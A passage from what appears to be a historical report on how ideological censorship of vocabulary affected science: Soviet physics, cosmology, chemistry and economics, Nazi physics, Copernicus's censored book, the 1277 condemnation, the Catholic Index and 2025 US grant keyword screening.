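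Kojevnikov (1996), in *President of Stalin's Academy*, uses archival records to trace how the attack on complementarity grew. Early in 1948 Moisei Markov, a physicist at the institute run by Sergei Vavilov, published a materialist reading of complementarity in *Problems of Philosophy*. Vavilov wrote the introduction and asked readers to respond with more than "branding with infamous labels". In April the philosopher Aleksandr Maksimov answered in the *Literary Gazette* that Bohr's philosophy belonged on the garbage heap, a phrase he took from Lenin. Pechenkin (2025) points out in *Ideological pressure on science in the Soviet Union* that Maksimov still did not want to reject quantum mechanics itself.

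After Lysenko's victory in August 1948, physicists at Moscow University saw a chance to challenge the Academy of Sciences. Their quarrel with it was mostly about posts and money. They complained that academicians monopolised the journals, and in 1944 they had refused to re-elect Igor Tamm to the chair of theoretical physics that he had created. In November 1948 the ministry drafted a request for a national conference against idealism in physics. Before signing it, Vavilov added a line that gave the Academy's physicists a part in the conference. Lysenko, by contrast, had won partly by holding his session in an academy he controlled.

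A committee spent three months and 41 long sessions preparing the event. The university's supporters attended at least twice as often as their opponents, spoke at least three times as often, and searched books and lectures for idealism. Vavilov's own draft speech listed "spontaneous" and "annihilation" as philosophically incorrect terms. Physicists say an atom emits light spontaneously when nothing outside prompts it, and that an electron and its antiparticle annihilate when they meet and turn into radiation. The words presumably offended because they suggested that events could lack causes and that matter could vanish.

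Committee members accused individual academicians of idealism, but none accused quantum mechanics as a whole. Most of the accused were Jewish, and critics also called them "cosmopolitans", then the word for people supposedly disloyal to their country. The draft resolution blamed Abram Joffe, head of a large Leningrad institute, for servility toward the West. It also asked for more graduate students and research money for the universities. Kojevnikov concludes that the conference would have rearranged the hierarchy of Soviet physics without banning any theory.

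The committee had reserved a hall for 600 people for 21 March 1949, but the conference did not take place. Physicists have long said that Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the nuclear project, warned the police chief Lavrentii Beria that it would delay the atomic bomb. Kojevnikov found no document to support this. Kurchatov had no bomb to show until 29 August, and nobody could safely argue, even in private, that true philosophy might harm true physics. According to the files, the minister proposed a new date of 10 May on 2 April, this time without Vavilov's signature. The head of Agitprop, Dmitrii Shepilov, advised the Secretariat to postpone the meeting because of poor preparation, without suggesting another date. The Secretariat agreed, and nobody ever set one. Pechenkin also finds no documented reason for the cancellation.

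The explanation that the Soviet Union left its physicists alone because it needed them to make a bomb may be older than the event it is meant to explain. It had already appeared in a TIME article, apparently from late 1948. The documents support it better for a later episode. In June 1952, when Soviet physicists had already produced atomic bombs, Maksimov attacked Einstein's theory of relativity in the navy's newspaper, and a group of leading nuclear physicists wrote secretly to Beria. *Problems of Philosophy* then printed a long article by the theorist Vladimir Fock on "ignorant criticism" of physics, and Maksimov published little after that.

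Physicists changed the wording of their textbooks but kept the calculations. Dmitrii Blokhintsev, who worked on the nuclear project, wrote the most popular Russian introduction to quantum mechanics. In the first edition he followed Bohr's ally Werner Heisenberg in treating the wave function, the expression from which physicists calculate probabilities, as a record of what people know about an electron. In the 1949 edition the wave function described an "ensemble", a large collection of particles prepared in the same way, which exists whether or not anybody observes it. Blokhintsev wrote in the preface that he had criticized foreign idealism. He cut some of this criticism from the 1976 edition.

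### Cosmology: a smaller word for the universe

In 1922 the Petrograd mathematician Alexander Friedmann showed that Einstein's equations allow an expanding universe. Astronomers later found that light from distant galaxies shifts towards red, as it would if the galaxies were moving away. In 1931 Georges Lemaître, a Belgian physicist and Catholic priest, proposed that the expansion had started from an explosive beginning.

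In the nineteenth century, Friedrich Engels insisted that the universe was infinite and eternal, because he feared that a universe running down towards a uniform temperature must once have been wound up, presumably by God. Kragh (2012), in *The Universe, the Cold War, and Dialectical Materialism*, traces the Soviet doctrine to Engels. In the philosophers' discussion of June 1947, Andrei Zhdanov attacked Lemaître by name and accused Western scientists of reviving "the fairy tale of the origin of the world from nothing". In December 1948 a conference of astronomers and physicists in Leningrad condemned the theory of the expanding universe for promoting clericalism, and one speaker, the science writer V. E. L'vov, called the theory a "cancerous tumor".

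Each model of the time broke one of the rules. Lemaître's universe had a beginning. The steady-state theory, which three Cambridge scientists published in 1948, made the universe infinite and eternal, but only by supposing that new matter constantly appears out of nothing. A universe that expands and contracts forever has no beginning, but under Einstein's equations its space is finite. The critics objected to what the equations described, so astronomers could not make any of these models acceptable by giving up a philosophical interpretation.

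Soviet astronomers avoided ideological trouble by using the word "metagalaxy", which the American astronomer Harlow Shapley had coined in 1934, for the galaxies within reach of observation. They could agree that the metagalaxy expands without making claims about anything larger, and they left the universe as a whole to philosophers. The new term changed the subject of their research as well as its wording, because the metagalaxy was a different and smaller object than the universe. Kragh reports that Soviet scientists published no model of the universe as a whole between 1934 and 1958, although nobody had formally banned such models, and he blames political pressure and self-censorship.

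The concept survived in books. Lev Landau and Evgenii Lifshitz set out the relativistic models in their physics textbooks, including those with a beginning in time, but treated them as mathematics, not as possible descriptions of the real universe. The leading Soviet astronomy journal printed no papers under the heading of cosmology from 1957 to 1959, then an average of seven per volume in the 1960s. Yakov Zel'dovich, who came from the nuclear weapons programme, wrote in 1962 that the universe had probably begun at infinite density. He did not have to rediscover the idea, because Soviet physicists had been able to read about it all along.

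Zhdanov's speech cannot explain the whole gap, which began thirteen years before it. During the Great Terror the police shot Boris Gerasimovich, director of the Pulkovo Observatory, and the young Leningrad cosmologist Matvei Bronstein, and such deaths would have discouraged others from the subject. Some scientists also had nonpolitical reasons to avoid it. Viktor Ambartsumian, the most eminent Soviet astrophysicist, thought the data far too poor to support claims about the whole universe, as did some Western astronomers, and Kragh considers Ambartsumian's reasons mainly scientific. But scientific doubt does not easily explain the opposition in China. After the physicist Fang Lizhi published a paper on the big bang in 1972, Maoist critics wrote some thirty papers against the theory, and one of them called it "political opium".

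### Chemistry and the molecules that do not exist

Chemists draw benzene as a ring of six carbon atoms with alternating single and double bonds, but measurements show that all six bonds are alike. In the 1930s the American chemist Linus Pauling treated the real molecule as a blend of several such structures, none of which exists by itself, and used quantum mechanics to calculate the blend. He called this resonance.

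Soviet chemists attacked Pauling's resonance theory on two grounds in 1949. Gennadii Chelintsev, an organic chemist at a military academy, accused its supporters of mechanicism for reducing chemistry to physics. Tatevskii and Shakhparonov, two younger chemists at Moscow University, objected that the theory described a real molecule as a combination of imaginary structures. They compared it with the philosophy of Ernst Mach, the Austrian physicist whom Lenin had accused of reducing objects to sensations. Their objection may have applied to more than they intended, because quantum mechanics in general describes complicated states as sums of simpler ones.

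In June 1951 the Academy of Sciences held the kind of national conference that the physicists had escaped. Its subject was the "theory of chemical structure", the approved alternative to Pauling's theory of resonance. The Russian chemist Aleksandr Butlerov had given that name to his account of molecules in the 1860s. The Academy's new president, Aleksandr Nesmeianov, was a chemist and tried to limit the damage. Supporters of resonance lost part-time jobs, and for a time the leading journals stopped taking their articles. Pechenkin remarks that such setbacks also happen without any ideology, and that the critics gained little from their conference. He still thinks the campaigns in physics and chemistry encouraged conformism and "limited the horizon of research".

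It is hard to say how much quantum chemistry went undone. Pechenkin points out that in 1973 two scientists at Nesmeianov's own institute, Bochvar and Galpern, used quantum chemistry to predict a hollow cage of carbon atoms, now called a fullerene. Their work shows that the field was healthy by then, but it is little evidence of what happened in the early 1950s, when a cautious student could easily have chosen another subject.

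### Economics: prices under another name

In 1938 engineers from a plywood trust asked the Leningrad mathematician Leonid Kantorovich how to get the most output from their machines. He turned the question into what mathematicians now call a linear programming problem, which means finding the largest value of a sum when resources are limited.

Suppose a plant has 40 hours of sawing and 60 hours of pressing. A door takes one hour of sawing and two of pressing, and counts 5 towards the plan. A panel takes one hour of each and counts 3. The best plan is 20 doors and 20 panels, for a total of 160. With one more hour of pressing, the plant can make 21 doors and 19 panels and reach 162. With one more hour of sawing, it can reach 161. An hour of pressing is therefore worth 2 and an hour of sawing 1, and the planner gets both values by solving the problem, without a market. If the manager values the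 hours in each product at these rates, they add up to 5 for a door and 3 for a panel. Economists in the West call these values shadow prices.

In 1939 Kantorovich gave the name "resolving multipliers" to numbers that rise when a machine is scarce, and he later called them "objectively determined valuations". He could not call them prices, because Marxist economists held that value comes from labour, and these numbers looked like marginal utility, the foundation of "bourgeois" price theory. Boldyrev (2024), in *Soviet Mathematics and Economic Theory in the Past Century*, describes a pervasive fear of "dirty words". Kantorovich left marginal utility out of his main book, partly from self-censorship. As late as 1967 the mathematician Viktor Volkonskii, working on economic planning, wrote "preference function" instead of the Western term "utility". Soviet statisticians called the study of queues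 the "theory of mass service".

Despite the new names, economists held up Kantorovich's work for years. He had finished a book on his method by 1942, but it did not appear in Russian until 1959. In the meantime, American mathematicians and economists independently worked out much the same theory. When opponents tried to deny him the Lenin Prize in 1964, Andrei Kolmogorov wrote in his defense that multipliers of this kind appear in many fields, and that anyone who rejected them as marginal utility would also have to declare the calculus of variations anti-Marxist. Kantorovich shared the Nobel prize in economics in 1975.

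Boldyrev compares mathematics, which flourished, with economics, which almost ceased to exist as a discipline. In the 1920s the Conjuncture Institute in Moscow, under Nikolai Kondratiev, did economic research that was respected abroad. The institute closed in 1928, and the state later persecuted Kondratiev and many of its members. Eugen Slutsky, one of the most important Russian economists, moved to statistics and the study of weather. Publishers translated Western books on the mathematics of planning, but hardly any on economic theory, apart from an elementary textbook by Paul Samuelson that censors had cut and annotated.

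Western economists used Soviet mathematics that Soviet economists ignored. A military question about aircraft pursuing one another led Lev Pontryagin's group to develop a method for finding the best way to control a system as it changes. Their book came out in English in 1962, and young economists at Stanford were soon using it to study how much a growing economy should save. Pontryagin, a loyal Communist, had no interest in such uses.

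Economics also offers the best evidence in any of these fields that people lacked a concept. Yuri Kabanov, a mathematician at the Central Economic Mathematical Institute in Moscow, came across an American paper on investment and asked his superior, "What is a portfolio?" The superior told him to forget about it, since socialist economies had no use for portfolios. Censorship isn't needed to explain why Kabanov had never learned the term, because the country had no financial markets. He began working on the mathematics of finance in the early 1990s, when markets opened.

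Soviet critics attacked mathematicians too. *Sobolev of the Euler School* (Kutateladze, 2008) recounts that in 1931 a group of Leningrad "mathematician-materialists" accused the senior professor Nikolai Günter of idealism and forced him out of his chair. Kantorovich, then about 20, was among the thirteen who endorsed the declaration against him. In 1936 the Moscow mathematician Nikolai Luzin lost his posts after a press campaign. Mathematicians could still prove theorems after both attacks, but an economist who left out prices, incentives and self-interest had little left to study.

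### Relativity without Einstein

Nazi Germany can be compared with the Soviet cases because its physicists worked with the same physics under a different ideology. Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark, both Nobel laureates, had campaigned since the 1920s against relativity as a Jewish theory. Lenard's four-volume textbook *German Physics*, published in 1936 and 1937, left out modern theory. In 1937 the SS weekly called Heisenberg a "white Jew" for teaching Einstein's ideas.

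Heisenberg appealed to Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, who cleared him a year later after an inquiry. Himmler advised him to separate research results from the researcher's personal and political attitudes in front of his students. Physicists could go on teaching relativity if they left out Einstein's name. In Munich in November 1940, supporters and opponents of modern physics agreed on a statement that special relativity belonged to established physics. They added that its four-dimensional mathematics was a useful aid and did not introduce a new conception of space and time. Soviet physicists soon drew a similar distinction.

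Removing Einstein's name from relativity was enough in Germany because the main charge concerned his ancestry. An accusation of idealism was harder to answer because it concerned what the theory meant. The Nazis also affected physics more through dismissals and appointments than through wording. A law of April 1933 drove Jewish scholars out of the universities, and the physicists who left included Max Born, who had helped create quantum mechanics at Göttingen. Lenard's and Stark's allies did most harm where they gained control of teaching. In 1939 they got Wilhelm Müller, an engineer who rejected modern theory, appointed to the Munich chair of Arnold Sommerfeld, who had trained a generation of theorists.

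### Which explanation fits?

Historians have offered at least four reasons why some sciences escaped biology's fate. According to Gerovitch, Krementsov explains the fates of physics and biology by their value in the Cold War, Kojevnikov credits the physicists' "skill – or luck", and Paul Josephson blames an arbitrary system. Gerovitch's own account of de-ideologization suggests a fourth reason, that scientists could more easily separate the technical core of some fields from its philosophy. The following compares these explanations with the history of the Soviet fields.

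| Field | Military use | Could scientists detach a technical core? | Most prominent politician or body involved | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetics | Little | Hardly | Stalin | Laboratories closed, teaching stopped |
| Quantum physics | Very high | Yes | Central Committee Secretariat | Research continued |
| Cosmology | None | Only as mathematics | Zhdanov | Models of the universe stopped, then revived |
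| Resonance theory | Indirect | Largely | Academy of Sciences | Mild penalties |
| Economics | Indirect | Only as mathematics | Stalin | Discipline nearly disappeared |

Military value explains why physicists could write to Beria in 1952 and expect help, but not why cosmologists, who were no use to the army, kept their posts after the war while geneticists lost theirs. Kragh argues that the Party cared much less about cosmology than about genetics. Practical importance could even be dangerous, since officials listened to Lysenko because they needed harvests and watched economists closely because they planned all production. Usefulness seems to have protected a theory when officials could test it decisively. They could see whether a bomb exploded, but a bad harvest or a failed plan could always have some cause other than the theory behind it.

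Whether scientists could separate a field's calculations from their interpretation predicts the kind of damage better than the amount. In quantum physics and chemistry, they could give up an interpretation and keep the calculations, so mainly the wording changed. In cosmology and economics, critics objected to the subject matter itself, and scientists changed their questions or left. But scientists had to win the right to decide what counted as interpretation. Philosophers classed complementarity as interpretation, where they had authority, while the Academy's physicists tried to class it as part of the theory. Geneticists had tried something similar by arguing that the gene was material, but this did not protect them.

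Sergei Vavilov's career shows that political skill could help a science while a dispute was still open. He preserved the Academy's say in the physics conference, did not sign the letter that tried to revive it, and let it lapse. Seven months earlier, he had held the same office and had the same talent for delay, yet he presided over the Academy's condemnation of genetics. By the time he had to act on genetics, Lysenko had already announced that the Central Committee had approved his report.

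The remaining explanation is chance, or at least Stalin's personal attention. He corrected Lysenko's speech by hand, but Kojevnikov found no evidence that Stalin took any part in the decision on physics. If Shepilov had written "10 May" in his note, the physicists might well have had their conference, and some of them would probably have lost their positions. I would not expect it to have produced a figure like Lysenko, because Maksimov had no theory to replace quantum mechanics, while Lysenko had a complete rival doctrine, an academy of his own and a promise of more food.

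### Isolation without a list of words

All these fields were also isolated from foreign colleagues at the same time, which makes the effect of vocabulary harder to measure. In 1935 Kolmogorov and his colleagues brought leading American and European mathematicians to a conference in Moscow. But through the 1940s and 1950s, according to Boldyrev, joint conferences, research visits and publication across the Iron Curtain were impossible. Scientists who cannot meet foreign colleagues may fall behind even if they are free to use any word.

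The First World War cut scientists off from one another without imposing any doctrine on their vocabulary. Allied and German scientists lost access to each other's journals and meetings, and after the war the Allies boycotted scientists from the defeated Central Powers. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, used this break to measure the value of foreign knowledge. They first showed that less of it was getting through: after 1914 scientists cited recent work from abroad less often, and the titles of papers from the two sides became less alike. They then compared scientists who had relied on the best research from abroad with those who had relied on the best research from home. Both groups lived through the war, but the first lost access to more of the research it had been building on.

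In a summary for VoxEU, the economists note that scientists who cite the best work also write the best papers, but this may only mean that outstanding people cite one another, as the founders of quantum physics did. The war provides better evidence because it cut scientists off from the work they needed for reasons unrelated to their talent.

Scientists who had depended on foreign work published fewer papers in the top journals and produced less research that led to Nobel nominations. They also introduced fewer new scientific words, including fewer that later appeared in patents. Schwarz and his co-authors found that output fell twice as much for scientists who had relied on the top 1 per cent of research as for those who had relied on the top 3 per cent. The most prolific scientists lost the most in absolute terms.

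The result on new words complicates attempts to detect censorship by counting terms, because scientists in a country that closes its borders are likely to coin fewer words even if the regime forbids none. The Soviet Union both restricted foreign contact and censored vocabulary, so a shortage of new terms there is weak evidence that censorship in particular was the cause.

The same comparison may help explain why Soviet mathematicians thrived behind the Iron Curtain. Kolmogorov and his students were among the best in the world, so a young probabilist in Moscow who lost touch with Paris or Princeton could still learn from leading researchers at home. A young economist after 1930 had lost both the foreign journals and the Conjuncture Institute.

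## Can an imposed vocabulary leave room for new ideas, or even supply them?

In 1924 the Leningrad physicist Yakov Frenkel wrote that the electrons carrying current through a metal belong to "the entire collective" of its atoms. Kojevnikov (1999), in *Freedom, collectivism, and quasiparticles*, argues that this socialist language helped physicists conceive of quasiparticles, which they now use to describe nearly every solid. If he is right, political language can expand what scientists imagine as well as restrict it. Historians have made similar claims about Marxist philosophy in Soviet psychology and biology, and about a bishop's ban in medieval Paris.

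### Electrons owned in common

Physicists around 1920 usually pictured the electrons in a metal as a gas moving freely among the atoms, following a model the German physicist Paul Drude published in 1900. But metals absorb much less heat than this model predicts. Frenkel also doubted that electrons could be free when such strong forces hold them inside a solid. He had read Drude's book in 1919 in a Crimean prison, where the anti-Bolshevik Whites were holding him for working in the local Soviet administration. Kojevnikov suggests that the setting may have helped, and notes that Russian uses the same word, *reshetka*, for the bars of a cell and the lattice of a crystal.

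In Frenkel's model, the atoms of a metal sit so close together that an electron circling one can cross to the next. The electron is bound to the metal as a whole but not to any single atom. Kojevnikov compares this with the Russian village commune, where peasant families owned the land jointly and periodically redistributed the plots. The electron also moves much faster than it would from heat alone, so it does not have to absorb heat as a gas would.

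Frenkel then extended the idea from electrons to gaps. If an atom leaves its place in a crystal, a neighbour can jump into the gap, leaving its own place empty. A physicist can follow this single "hole" as it moves in the opposite direction instead of tracking thousands of atoms. In 1931 he treated energy similarly. An atom that has absorbed light can pass the extra energy to its neighbour, so a packet of energy crosses the crystal while the atoms stay in place. He later called this packet an exciton. His friend Igor Tamm, also a socialist, had already described the vibrations of a crystal as particles, which Frenkel named phonons.

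Physicists now call all of these quasiparticles. They carry energy and momentum and collide with one another, but they exist only inside a material, because they are movements of its parts. Kojevnikov lists five kinds from before 1950, four of them proposed by Soviet physicists. He concludes that the collectivist conception of freedom "enabled" the new language and some of its mathematics. Frenkel had a word for a state between bound and free that Felix Bloch lacked when, in 1928, he gave the first rigorous account of how electrons pass through a crystal. Bloch approached the problem from the two extremes, treating electrons as nearly free or as tightly bound.

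The exciton, an excitation that travels through a solid without carrying current, fits Kojevnikov's argument best. Most physicists of the 1930s adopted band theory, which treats the electrons in a solid as waves that may have only certain ranges of energy. On that theory, light absorbed by an insulator should release an electron that can carry current, so the exciton looked paradoxical even to Frenkel's colleagues. Frenkel defended it because he thought of energy, like electrons, as something the atoms shared. In 1951 the Leningrad spectroscopist Evgenii Gross observed its signature in copper oxide.

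Physicists would probably have reached these ideas without socialism, though perhaps later. Tamm justified the phonon in print by analogy with the photon, the particle of light, and used no political metaphor. Rudolf Peierls, working in Zurich, regarded the same particles as ordinary sound waves in quantum form, and his formulas were equivalent to Tamm's. Three physicists based in the United States worked out the mathematics of the exciton within a year of Frenkel's 1936 paper, without mentioning collectivism. Because they were building on his proposal, their work shows that others could develop the idea without his politics, but it doesn't show that they would have thought of it themselves.

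Frenkel's metaphor also misled him. Until he died in 1952, he resisted band theory's explanation of why metals conduct and insulators do not, which physicists still accept.

No one imposed the metaphor of collectivised electrons on Frenkel. His socialism came from his father, who sympathised with the Socialist Revolutionaries, a peasant party that the Bolsheviks suppressed, and he published the idea five years before Stalin's campaign to collectivise farms. The campaign did make the idea easier to teach. A student remembered that talk of "collectivization" fixed the physics in his mind for life. But when Frenkel spoke of the "forced collectivization of electrons", critics on his institute's academic council accused him of mocking the collective farms. Philosophers also attacked him for calling phonons "fictive particles". His work is good evidence that political ideas can suggest scientific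 ones, but little evidence that vocabulary control can, since officials mostly policed a metaphor he had chosen himself.

Official policy may have helped less directly. In a later talk, *"More is Different," or the "Transition from Quantity to Quality"*, Kojevnikov connects Soviet work on metals and systems of many particles with two official principles, the planners' demand that science be useful and the Marxist view that complex things do not reduce to simple ones. Money mattered as well. MIT Technology Review's *Peering in at Soviet Science* quotes the American historian Loren Graham's conclusion that, in terms of scientific results, state support "counted for more than the repression".

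### Marxism as a resource for Vygotsky and Oparin

Graham also makes the broadest case that Marxist philosophy was fruitful. According to Science Musings (1989), he argues that many Soviet scientists quoted dialectical materialism only for protection, but others believed it and used it. In a review of his 1987 book, Lubrano names the physicist Vladimir Fock and the biochemist Alexander Oparin among the believers. A historian who treats every Marxist phrase as relabelling will miss the cases where the philosophy guided the research.

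Oparin proposed that life arose in stages. Simple carbon compounds on the early Earth combined into larger ones, which gathered into droplets that took in material from their surroundings, and the more stable droplets lasted longer. The official philosophy, with its separate laws for living things, suited this account. Biologists could use that philosophy to explain life without invoking a soul or reducing life to the chemistry of single molecules. Young, a historian of science, quotes Western biologists who said they consciously used Marxism to guide their research and who counted work on the origin of life among its successes.

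Oparin first published his theory of the origin of life in 1924, before Soviet scientists had to write in the terms of dialectical materialism. The British biologist J. B. S. Haldane proposed a similar theory in 1929, before he became a Marxist. To get started, the theory therefore needed only a general belief that life came from non-living matter, which many Western scientists shared.

Marxism more plausibly affected how Oparin developed it. He treated life as a property of an organised whole and, as Graham told the magazine Knife, did not work within a DNA approach. The geneticist Hermann Muller thought that life began with a gene. Oparin's view fitted Lysenko's biology, which Oparin supported as head of the Academy's biology department after 1948. He could keep studying how the first droplets fed and grew at a time when few Soviet biologists could safely study how the first gene copied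 itself.

Vygotsky's account of how children learn to think probably owed more to Marxism. Marx and Engels had argued that people change themselves by making and using tools. Vygotsky extended this to signs. Someone who ties a knot in a handkerchief as a reminder is using an object to control their own memory. He thought children first use speech with other people and later turn it inward to direct their own thinking. Blunden (2009) compares Vygotsky's criticism of rival schools of psychology with Marx's criticism of economists, but also stresses Vygotsky's training in literary criticism and his use of European culture when others in Russia were attacking it.

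Parts of Vygotsky's theory existed elsewhere. The French psychologist Pierre Janet, whom he cited, thought that people learn to command themselves by first commanding one another. George Herbert Mead, a philosopher in Chicago, traced the self to conversation without drawing on Marx. The comparison of signs with tools helped Vygotsky turn the idea into experiments on how children master signs, which neither Janet nor Mead did. He worked mostly in the 1920s, while several versions of Marxist psychology were still competing. In 1936, two years after his death, the Party condemned pedology, the study of children to which he had contributed, and publishers did not reissue his main book for another twenty years.

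### Copernicus made hypothetical

A restriction can also leave part of a theory usable, as Catholic censors deliberately did with Copernicus. His *De revolutionibus* (1543) argued that the Earth spins and travels round the Sun. In March 1616 the Congregation of the Index, the Roman office responsible for forbidden books, suspended it "until corrected". Gingerich (1981), in *The Censorship of Copernicus' De revolutionibus*, describes an internal report explaining the decision. According to the report, the Church needed astronomy for its calendar, and removing the Earth's motion would have destroyed the whole system. It therefore recommended that where Copernicus's statements about this motion were not hypothetical, the censors should "make them hypothetical".

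The Congregation published the corrections in 1620. Owners were to change one chapter's title from "On the demonstration of the three-fold motion of the earth" to "On the hypothesis of the three-fold motion of the earth and its demonstration". The Vatican Observatory prints the complete list, and nearly every change is in the preface or the first of the six books. The only later one removes a phrase that called the Earth a star. The geometry and tables that astronomers used to predict the planets' positions did not change.

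Many astronomers had already read Copernicus this way. An anonymous preface, added by a Lutheran clergyman overseeing the printing, said that the hypotheses "need not be true nor even probable" as long as they gave the right positions, and Lutheran universities taught the book on those terms. Soviet physicists and computer engineers later used much the same compromise. But it left out the question of what moves the planets. Johannes Kepler looked for a force because he believed that the planets really do circle the Sun, while someone who regarded the motion as a calculating device had no reason to look for one.

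Most owners ignored the corrections. Gingerich examined nearly every surviving sixteenth-century copy and found that 33 of about 400 in Europe had been censored. After tracing where the books were in 1620, he concluded that owners or censors had altered about 60 per cent of the copies in Italy, relatively few elsewhere, and none in Spain or Portugal. Galileo struck out the passages in his own copy so lightly that they remained legible. Gingerich thinks the decree mainly gave Copernicus publicity, but he says Galileo's trial in 1633 destroyed creative science in Italy for several generations.

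### A ban on saying "impossible"

The French physicist and historian Pierre Duhem claimed that one act of censorship had made new ideas possible. On 7 March 1277 Étienne Tempier, the bishop of Paris, condemned 219 theses under discussion in the university's arts faculty, many of them connected with Aristotle and his Arabic commentators. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Condemnation of 1277* records that anyone who taught or listened to the theses faced excommunication unless they reported themselves within seven days.

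Tempier condemned the thesis that God "could not make several worlds", which appears in SUNY Geneseo's *The Condemnation of 1277 (Examples)*. He also condemned the claim that God could not move the heavens in a straight line because this would leave a vacuum. Aristotle had argued that there can be only one world and that a void cannot exist. Tempier forbade people to say that God was unable to create other worlds or a void, but he did not require anyone to believe that either existed.

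Once scholars had to grant that there could be more than one world, they could ask what would follow. Aristotle taught that a stone falls because it seeks the centre of the world, so which centre would it seek if there were two worlds? Duhem thought such questions had freed scholars from Aristotle. In a passage that *The Condemnations of Paris of 1277 and the Origins of Modern Science* (2022) quotes, he wrote that if he had to date the birth of modern science, he would choose 1277.

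The Stanford Encyclopedia reports that no one in the field still accepts that date, though the historian Edward Grant defends a more careful version of Duhem's view. Duhem relied heavily on Jean Buridan, a fourteenth-century Paris master who held that a thrower gives a stone an "impetus" that keeps it moving. Buridan's theory developed Aristotle's physics more than it rejected it. Before Tempier acted, Thomas Aquinas had already discussed whether there could be more than one world. The 2022 article argues that the view behind the condemnation was an obstacle to science. A scholar who appeals to God's unlimited power has less reason to look for necessary causes in nature.

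Tempier's ban probably made imaginary worlds a more common subject of argument in Paris, but scholars did not come to believe in them. In 1377 Nicole Oresme argued at length that God could create several worlds, then concluded that there had only ever been one. The ban also closed off other arguments. Peter of Auvergne, who wrote about Aristotle's account of the heavens both before and after 1277, changed his position on whether the world is eternal. Bachelors of theology had to swear not to defend condemned articles.

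### The cost of the Index in Italy

Historians can point to ideas that survived censorship more easily than to ideas that never appeared. In *Catholic Censorship and the Demise of Knowledge Production in Early Modern Italy*, Blasutto and de la Croix (2023) tried to estimate what was missing. They collected the names of scholars who belonged to Italian universities and academies between 1400 and 1750, nearly 3,000 of whom published. They counted each scholar's publications in modern library catalogues, including later editions, and checked which scholars appeared on the Index, the list of forbidden books that Rome first issued in 1559.

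| Period | Italy | Great Britain and Ireland | All Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1400–1469 | 72 | 15 | 27 |
| 1470–1539 | 93 | 77 | 53 |
| 1540–1609 | 73 | 146 | 61 |
| 1610–1679 | 40 | 210 | 59 |
| 1680–1749 | 27 | 137 | 51 |

The table gives the median number of publications per published scholar. Italian scholars led until the Index appeared and then fell behind. The Church censored the most prominent authors first. Among scholars of 1470–1539, the median censored author had nearly 1,200 publications, compared with 93 for all Italian scholars. By 1680–1749 the figures were about 170 and 27. The best authors may have moved to safer subjects, or the Church may have changed its targets. Michelangelo Ricci, a capable Roman mathematician, gave up mathematics for canon law and became an authority on it.

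To separate censorship from other causes, the two economists built a model in which authors learn from the books they can find and then write new ones. Books are either compliant or "revolutionary", and printers choose the better manuscript they are offered. If *m* is the share of printers producing revolutionary books, and censors remove a fraction *β* of those books, the share in the next generation is:

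(1 − *β*)*m*² / [(1 − *β*)*m*² + (1 − *m*)²]

The model squares the share of revolutionary books because that share affects both how many of them people can read and how good they are. Without censorship, revolutionary books gain ground whenever they start with more than half the market. Blasutto and de la Croix estimate that the Church removed 18 per cent of them, which raises the threshold to about 55 per cent. Italy started just below that, at 52 per cent, so in the model the revolutionary share falls to 29 per cent by 1680–1749, whereas it rises to 62 per cent without censorship.

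They conclude that without censorship the average logarithm of publications per scholar would have been 43 per cent higher in 1680–1749, which means roughly six times as many publications for a typical scholar. About half of the difference comes from books that later authors could not read, and the other half from talent moving into compliant work. Italy's economic decline had a smaller effect. If income per person had not fallen, the same average would have been 12 per cent higher.

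The estimate depends heavily on the model, ranging from 27 to 59 per cent under different assumptions and samples. The main version leaves out fear of the Inquisition, so it may attribute to the Index some damage that Galileo's trial did, though the economists add self-censorship in one of their checks. Because the measure counts later editions, it also partly reflects fame acquired after death. The model does reproduce the British rise fairly well when the economists remove censorship and lower the starting level of knowledge, even though they did not use British publications to estimate how it works. But Britain differed from Italy in many other ways, including its trade and religion.

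The Index also banned whole books, a much broader form of control than changing a chapter title. The Church had trouble enforcing its bans outside Italy, and readers in Paris or London could buy uncorrected copies of Copernicus. Italian scholars had to work with whatever their own printers and libraries still offered. In the model, the greatest loss comes in the last generation, more than a century after the first Index.

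## What happened to the text of US research grants when agencies screened them for listed words?

In March 2025 the leaders of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest public funder of medical research, told staff to obtain new versions of certain grant documents with "the DEI language removed", even where the project did not support DEI (diversity, equity and inclusion) at all. This resembled the order of the Roman censors in 1620, who had owners of Copernicus's book alter a few lines and leave the tables alone. NIH publishes a summary of every grant each year, so researchers have been able to compare thousands of summaries from before and after the instruction.

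### How the lists spread

The most influential word list came from Congress. In October 2024 the Republican staff of the Senate Commerce Committee, then in the minority, accused the National Science Foundation (NSF) of funding political ideology as science. NSF pays for about a quarter of federally supported basic research at universities. The staff searched the descriptions of 32,198 NSF grants that started between January 2021 and April 2024 and flagged 3,483, worth $2.05 billion. An appendix listed the 699 words and phrases they searched for, which included "advocates", "biases", "historically" and "clean energy", according to Higher Ed Dive.

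ProPublica reported that the committee's staff tried to allow for different uses of their keywords but did not read every grant. Michigan Public (2025) reported that one flagged grant had let thousands of students experience an eclipse together. In *Only About 40% Of The Cruz "Woke Science" Database Is Woke Science*, published on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander checked a random sample by hand and judged that about 40 per cent of it fit the committee's description. If his sample is representative, the committee had found about 1,400 grants of the kind it objected to, or roughly 4 per cent of those it searched.

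On 20 and 21 January 2025 President Trump signed executive orders against DEI programmes and "gender ideology", one of which told agencies to end "equity-related" grants. NSF later told a court that it had built its own keyword list from the Senate report. It used an internal search tool to choose grants for cancellation "using general criteria", without assessing each one, and notified researchers by form letter. A leaked diagram of its review procedure, which AURA Lab's *Banned-Word Checker* reproduces as a web tool, shows that a flagged term in the title or abstract settled a proposal's category, and reviewers checked no further.

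NIH both cancelled and edited grants. Higher Ed Dive describes court filings that link some cancellations to single phrases. NIH ended an $800,000 study of discrimination and health among older gay men because the title contained "structural racism", and a study of dementia among Black women over the same phrase. Both studies were at the University of California, San Francisco, and have since resumed under court orders. Science News' *See the alarming extent of NIH and NSF funding cuts in 2025* counts more than 3,800 grants that NIH and NSF terminated or froze in 2025, while the researchers suing NIH put its cancellations alone at over 4,000.

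The editing began with guidance that NIH issued on 4 March 2025, quoted from court papers in *Still funded, no longer counted* (Xie, Zhang and Wang, 2026). The guidance sorted awards by the part DEI played in them. If a project did "not support DEI activities, but may contain language related to DEI", officials were to ask for a revised application or progress report before releasing the next year's money. This report treats that as an official demand to change only the wording.

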